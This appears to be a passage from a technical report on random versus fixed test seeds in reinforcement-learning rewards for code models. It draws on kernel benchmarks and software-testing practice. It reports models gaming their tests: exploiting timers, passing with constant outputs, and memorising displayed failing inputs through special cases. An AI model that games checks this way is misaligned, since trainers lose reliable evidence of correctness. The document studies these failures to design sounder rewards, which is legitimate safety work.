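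They also removed benchmark problems that a kernel could solve by filling the output with a constant. The constant was the right answer for every input in those problems, so no choice of seed could have fixed the flaw.

### Storing verdicts

Storing test results can make a test's errors persistent, even if the test uses fresh seeds. Tehrani and colleagues' evaluator runs each kernel on inputs drawn from the problem's specification and stores the result. If the model later writes the same kernel, apart from comments and formatting, the evaluator returns the stored result instead of running the code again. Over three weeks, about 16% of lookups found a match, which saved 228 hours of evaluation.

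If a faulty kernel passes its first test by luck, every later copy passes too, just as it would under a fixed seed that missed the fault. The effect is narrower than that of a fixed seed, because kernels with the same fault but different code are still tested separately. Like a shared seed, storing results also has the advantage of guaranteeing that identical kernels in a group get the same reward.

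A trainer could keep most of the savings by treating passes and fails differently. If the check never rejects correct code, the evaluator can safely store fails. After a pass, it could reuse the stored speed measurement but rerun the correctness check on new inputs. It should rerun kernels that failed because of time limits or memory shortages before storing the result, since otherwise a temporary overload on the machine would leave a correct kernel permanently recorded as a fail.

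### Filtering out unreliable tests

Storing inputs lets a trainer screen every test before training, and Chambon and colleagues' data show that this screening is important. On the 257 sampled problems, their generated tests initially lowered the average pass rate of human solutions labelled correct from almost 100% to 90%. Some inputs broke the problem's rules or took too long to process, and some tests accepted only one answer when the problem had several valid ones. In other cases, the test was right and the solution had a bug.

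The filter removed correctness tests on which more than 20% of the trusted solutions ran out of time, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different output. It could remove at most 25% of a problem's generated tests for timeouts, and at most 30% of the remainder for crashes or different outputs. The pipeline then dropped any problem that still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions.

With fresh seeds, nobody can inspect each input in advance. If a trainer redrew inputs from unfiltered model-written generators, correct programs could fail by chance, just as incorrect ones can pass by chance. One safeguard is to run a few trusted solutions on each new input and discard the input if their outputs disagree. Another is to write a separate check that the input obeys the problem's rules.

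This filter finds tests that reject correct programs, but a flaky test may accept all of them during screening. Finding flaky tests requires repeated runs, such as the three runs of each known-good repair described earlier for software projects. Chambon and colleagues' data also show signs of flakiness on two problems, where the pass rate of correct solutions rose after they added tests. This would be impossible if verdicts were stable, because extra tests can't make passing easier. They attribute the rise to time limits that the same solution met in one run and missed in another.

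Speed measurements were much less stable. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the machines used for training, a program's speed ranking changed by 41 percentage points on average. They then moved the tests to a separate cluster that isolates each program from the others. There, with the ranking method they chose, a program's score changed by only about three points between repeated measurements.

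Much of the risk of rejecting a correct kernel comes from rounding. Lin and colleagues ran the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measured how much error they had to allow, and set the absolute tolerance 25% above that. Gao and colleagues add a rule for outputs near zero, where a tiny rounding difference can produce a large relative error. If a kernel fails the ordinary check only on such outputs, it can still pass if it makes no more than twice as many errors as the reference program does on a CPU at the same precision. Rules like these make fresh inputs safer to use, but a looser tolerance also lets more low-precision kernels pass.

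### Comparisons between fixed test sets

These accounts are good evidence of what teams do and how their models cheated, but much weaker evidence about the effect of seeds, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks, tolerances and safeguards. For example, 33% of the kernels in CUDA-L1 exploited the timer and 14.5% of the submissions to SOL-ExecBench cheated in some way, but we can't infer from the difference whether randomised trials discourage cheating.

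Two of the papers compare test sets within one training set-up, but they vary the number of stored inputs, not whether the inputs change. In one, Chambon and colleagues trained three models both with the original tests alone and with the additional correctness tests. All three solved a slightly lower share of LiveCodeBench problems at the first attempt with the additional tests: 42.6% against 44.2%, 50.7% against 52.7%, and 55.3% against 56.4%. The differences are too small to show that the extra tests did harm, but they show no benefit either. Like Zhang's experiment with MBPP, this result suggests that closing gaps in a fixed test does not always produce a visibly better model.

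The other comparison gave Qwen3-4B either 5, 10 or 20 stored inputs per problem, in addition to the examples in the problem statement. It solved 35.8%, 36.7% and 36.5% of problems at the first attempt, respectively. More inputs made the score a better guide to correctness, but the improvement from 10 to 20 was small.

The seed policy could easily have an effect as small as these differences, which would be hard to separate from ordinary variation between runs. Chambon and colleagues tried to fix the random seeds and the problem order, but repeated runs still differed, partly because the timing of the many machines affected training. For their smallest model, two single runs would have to differ by about two percentage points in correctness to exceed this variation. Detecting a one-point effect of fresh seeds would therefore take several runs under each policy. Chambon and colleagues' generators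 could already supply fresh inputs for this comparison, and the trusted solutions could provide the expected outputs.

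## Software testers' experience with random and fixed seeds

Software developers have argued for years about whether to use fresh or fixed seeds, mostly for continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds and tests the software after every change. Their evidence comes more from practical experience than from controlled comparisons, but they have dealt with several problems that training pipelines share, such as reproducing a failure caused by a random input.

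### Seeds and saved failures in Hypothesis

Hypothesis has several features for repeating inputs, and its documentation gives each a different purpose.

| Feature | What it does | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| derandomize | Derives the seed from the test function, so every run uses the same inputs | Quick, repeatable checks on every change |
| @seed | Uses a seed that the developer supplies | Reproducing a failure |
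| Database of failing examples | Saves failing inputs and tries them again before drawing new ones | Fast debugging on a developer's own machine |
| @example | Always runs a particular input, in addition to the random ones | Inputs that the test must never skip |

The Hypothesis reference suggests running quick deterministic tests on every change and a longer random run each night. On a developer's machine, the `derandomize` setting is off by default. Since November 2024, Hypothesis has used different defaults when it detects a CI server, and in current versions these turn `derandomize` on.

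Hypothesis assumes it is running on a CI server if an environment variable named CI has any value. If a training cluster set that variable, every program for a task would be tested on the same inputs, even though nobody had chosen a fixed seed. Supplying a seed for each evaluation overrides this default.

The database could also make a program's verdict depend on which programs ran before it. Outside CI it is on by default, and it stores failing inputs by test, regardless of which program failed. If one rollout fails, the library may try the same input first on the next rollout. A trainer can avoid this by switching the database off and saving failing inputs separately.

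Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* warns developers not to rely on the database for correctness, because an upgrade or a change to the test may discard its entries. A January 2025 release changed the storage format, and existing entries did not carry over. *Property-Based Testing in Practice using Hypothesis* (De Koning, 2025) examined 87 tests from seven large Python projects and found @example in 19 of them, with about seven inputs each. Few tests changed settings, and those that did usually changed the number of inputs or the time limit. Most developers apparently leave the choice of seed to the library or to project-wide settings.

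### Why builds often use fixed seeds

The software engineer Nelson Elhage makes the best case for repeatable tests in *Two kinds of testing*, a post on his blog Made of Bugs. (Hypothesis' tutorial refers readers to it for advice on the derandomize setting.) He separates testing whether a program is correct from testing whether a change has broken something that used to work. Builds are mainly for the second, and Elhage writes that finding new bugs in a build can be "an explicit anti-goal". If a random input exposes an old bug in somebody else's code, a developer has to investigate a problem that the change didn't cause, and may not know enough about that code to fix it.

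Such failures can be frequent even if each test rarely fails. Suppose a project has 500 property-based tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of finding an old bug. With fresh seeds, at least one test fails in 39% of builds. With fixed seeds, the tests use the same inputs as in the previous build, so the latest change is usually the cause of a new failure.

Goulding (2012), in *Run your tests in a deterministic random order*, describes a compromise between random and fixed seeds. His colleagues had been restarting failed builds to avoid dealing with tests that passed only in certain orders. He therefore took the seed for the test order from the number of the change under review, so that each change got a new order but kept it when its build was restarted. A few days later, a colleague's change kept failing an unrelated test. They found that the new order had exposed an existing fault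 in another test, which altered some settings and didn't restore them.

Fixed seeds also need maintenance. In another post on Made of Bugs, Elhage points out that a small change to a generator can alter the inputs of many tests, so a developer who adds one new case may cause failures elsewhere. A test can also fail because its generator happens to produce too few usable inputs, and with a fixed seed it keeps failing until someone changes the seed.

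### Searching for faults separately from the build

*The pain of randomized testing* (MacIver, 2015) describes the second of these maintenance problems. MacIver, who created Hypothesis, considered fixed seeds workable but objected that they make a build repeatable by ignoring the bugs it misses. He compared property-based testing with fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs, often for hours or days, to make it fail. Developers run a long fuzzing search outside the build for as long as they can, then add the inputs it finds to the build's tests.

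MacIver proposed the same arrangement for Hypothesis. A long-running process would collect interesting inputs in a database, and the build would run only those. Builds would be repeatable and fast, and the search could use as much computing time as the developers wanted.

Elhage later proposed a similar system with three modes. By default, a test would run only a short list of inputs stored in readable form with the code. A second mode would generate candidates and keep any that failed, plus a small set that together exercised most of the program. A third would search indefinitely and print each failure in a form a developer could paste into the list. He was partly concerned about speed, since 100 random inputs take ten times as long to run as ten well-chosen ones. Hypothesis now has most of the parts needed for this system. Developers can restrict a test to its explicit examples, and a companion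 tool, HypoFuzz, does the continuous search.

How long the search should last depends on the faults. *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques* (Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) found that fuzzing for 15 minutes instead of the customary 24 hours can uncover important bugs but may miss sophisticated ones. The developers of the TigerBeetle database report in *February in TigerLand* (2025) that they run fuzzers continuously on 1,000 processor cores and that a dashboard lists the seeds that caused failures.

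### Fresh seeds that developers can replay

TigerBeetle's *A Tale Of Four Fuzzers* (2025) gives two reasons for not fixing every test's seed at a number such as 42. First, a test runs many thousands of times, so new inputs each time would cover far more without extra computation per run. If a fault affects 0.1% of inputs, a fixed batch of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it in every build, whereas fresh batches of 100 have a 99% chance of finding it within 50 builds. Second, a failure on any seed means that either the code or the test has a bug, and it is better to know about it.

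The same article warns against fresh seeds that nobody records, because they make a one-in-a-million failure very hard to reproduce. Printing the seed at the end of the test doesn't help if the program crashes first. In Zig, the programming language TigerBeetle uses, the test runner draws the seed outside the test process and prints it even after a crash. Similarly, a patch for the version-control system Mercurial makes its test runner choose and print the seed for Python's hash randomisation. Recording the hash seed this way could help in training on software repairs, where hash randomisation was a major cause of inconsistent verdicts.

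TigerBeetle's developers use a fixed seed to check a generator. One of their tests feeds random codes to a function that should accept valid codes and reject others. Their first generator produced no valid code in 100 million attempts, so they changed it and added a check that 200,000 draws include more than 50 valid codes and more than 100,000 invalid ones. Those counts vary by chance, so the check uses a fixed seed, and the test then runs again with a fresh one. A trainer could likewise use a fixed seed to check that a generator produces enough lists with repeated values. A model could not exploit this check, because no program earns a reward from it.

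Some tests contain unintended randomness. In *Beyond flaky tests*, Dubien describes a test that reads the clock twice and fails if the clock moves backwards in between. Dubien maintains fast-check, a property-based testing library for JavaScript, and suggests drawing values such as clock readings from the library's generator, so that developers can trace any failure to a value and a seed. The library can also choose the order in which simultaneous operations finish, which would otherwise depend on timing.

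A seed reproduces a failure only with the same version of the code. TigerBeetle's *Random Fuzzy Thoughts* explains that an update to the generator can make an old seed produce a completely different input, so it is safer to save the input itself. Updates can also change how often each input occurs. After a Hypothesis release in February 2024, the share of generated integer lists that were empty fell from about 5% to 1–2%. In training, such an update would change the pass probability of any program that mishandles particular inputs, so the library version should stay the same throughout a run.

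### Where the comparison with training breaks down

Some of this experience applies directly to reinforcement learning. Restarting a build until it passes is the same mistake as rewarding a program for passing any one of several runs. Testing old and new code on the same inputs makes the comparison fairer, as does using the same seed for every program in a group.

However, the main argument for fixed seeds hardly applies to rewards. Each rollout is a new program, so a test can't fail because of an old bug that someone else introduced. If the property is sound and the machine is reliable, every failure is caused by a bug in the program that receives the reward. An unlucky result also does less damage in training, where it is one of thousands that contribute to the model's weights, than in software development, where it may take up a developer's afternoon.

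Fixed seeds are also riskier in training than in software testing. Developers seldom optimise code against a seed, and they usually fix the mistake behind a failure. A bug that the seed misses stays in the software but does not become more common. In training, each batch of test results changes the model's weights and makes programs that pass more likely, even those that pass only because of the seed. The success of fixed seeds in software builds is therefore weak evidence that they are safe as rewards.

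Fixed inputs are still useful for testing the training software itself. Before each run, a trainer can use them to check a few programs already known to be correct or faulty. If a verdict has changed since the last run, the cause is in the checker or the machine's configuration.

### A mixed schedule for training

The following schedule combines these methods with the earlier calculations and training results. It is inferred from that evidence and has not been tested, and its numbers are only illustrative.

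1. Draw a fresh seed at every training step and log it. One way is to hash a secret master seed together with the task's name and the step number, much as Goulding used the number of the change. A run that restarts after a crash then draws the same inputs again, and repeating an evaluation can't change the verdict through a luckier draw. Generate the inputs outside the process that runs the model's program, so that the program can't read the seed. Log the versions of the test, the generator and their libraries as well.

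2. Choose shared or independent seeds within each group. A shared seed with 500 inputs per run, stopping at the first failure, is a reasonable starting point, since runs of that length rarely end in ties. For independent seeds, include the rollout's number in the hash.

3. Save failing inputs for replay. First run the input again on the program that failed and on a trusted solution, and save it only if the program fails again and the solution passes. This excludes most failures caused by the machine or by a mistake in the property. Saved inputs help most with rare faults. Suppose 160 programs for one task all fail on the same one list in 10,000. A run of 100 fresh lists catches each program only 1% of the time, but there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 160 runs finds a revealing list. Once saved, that list catches every later program that fails on it.

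4. Limit the saved inputs' share of the reward. For example, use them in one group in five, and always together with fresh inputs, so that no program can pass on saved inputs alone. In the example above, a program with the rare fault then has an average reward of 0.79. Adding a special case for the saved list raises this to 0.99, so memorising it gains at most 0.2. Giving saved inputs a small weight in every group would be less effective, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the weighting. Replace each saved input after a set number of uses.

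5. Keep separate seeds for a final audit. Don't use them in training, to filter tasks or to choose between saved versions of the model. After training, sample new programs and test each on a long run of inputs from these seeds. If the programs pass the saved inputs but fail on similar new ones, the model has probably memorised the saved ones.

Software testing tools offer precedents for handling saved inputs. *Changes to the Hypothesis example database* (2015) describes an early version of the library that reused saved examples with a set probability and otherwise generated new ones. Schemathesis' *crash reproduction* describes a testing tool that deletes a recorded failure once the operation passes on a later run. That rule suits a developer who has fixed a bug, but it suits training less well because the next rollout may have the same fault.

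Step 4 has the least evidence, because none of the training experiments measured how quickly a model adapts to a few saved inputs. A trainer worried about this could skip steps 3 and 4 and use only fresh inputs, but would then catch rare faults less often.

The audit should also use a second generator if possible, preferably one somebody else wrote. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes a bug that made some multi-field searches return nothing when matching records existed. None of the database's roughly 20 fuzzers found the bug, although four of them ran queries. Jepsen, an outside project that tests databases, found it with its own queries and its own model of the correct answers.

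### Logged seeds and visible failures

Logging each fresh seed makes verdicts as reproducible as a fixed seed would, without reusing inputs in training. If a verdict at step 412 looks wrong, the trainer can look up its seed, regenerate the inputs and run the program again, while the model still gets new inputs at step 413. Two training runs can also use the same series of seeds, which makes them easier to compare. The log can't reproduce a time-out on a busy machine, so the trainer should also record the reason for each failure.

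The model and its programs must not have access to the log or the saved inputs. By default, Hypothesis stores failing inputs in a folder inside the working directory, where a program under test may be able to read them. A coding agent could exploit Elhage's readable list of examples even more easily if it could open the file.

Developers want to see a failing input because it helps them find the mistake, and it could help a coding agent too. But showing the input has the same drawback, because it makes the input easy to memorise. A list of ten integers from −20 to 20 reveals about 54 bits of information, far more than a verdict does.

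Suppose an agent sees one failing list after each attempt and adds a special case for that list instead of fixing the 1% fault. A fixed batch of 100 lists that reveals the fault contains on average only 1.6 failing lists, so one or two special cases are usually enough to pass that test for the rest of training. With fresh lists, the same special cases barely change the failure rate, and the program still passes only 37% of the time. A trainer who wants to show failing inputs should therefore calculate the reward on new ones, drawn after the agent submits its final version, and keep the displayed inputs out of the saved set.
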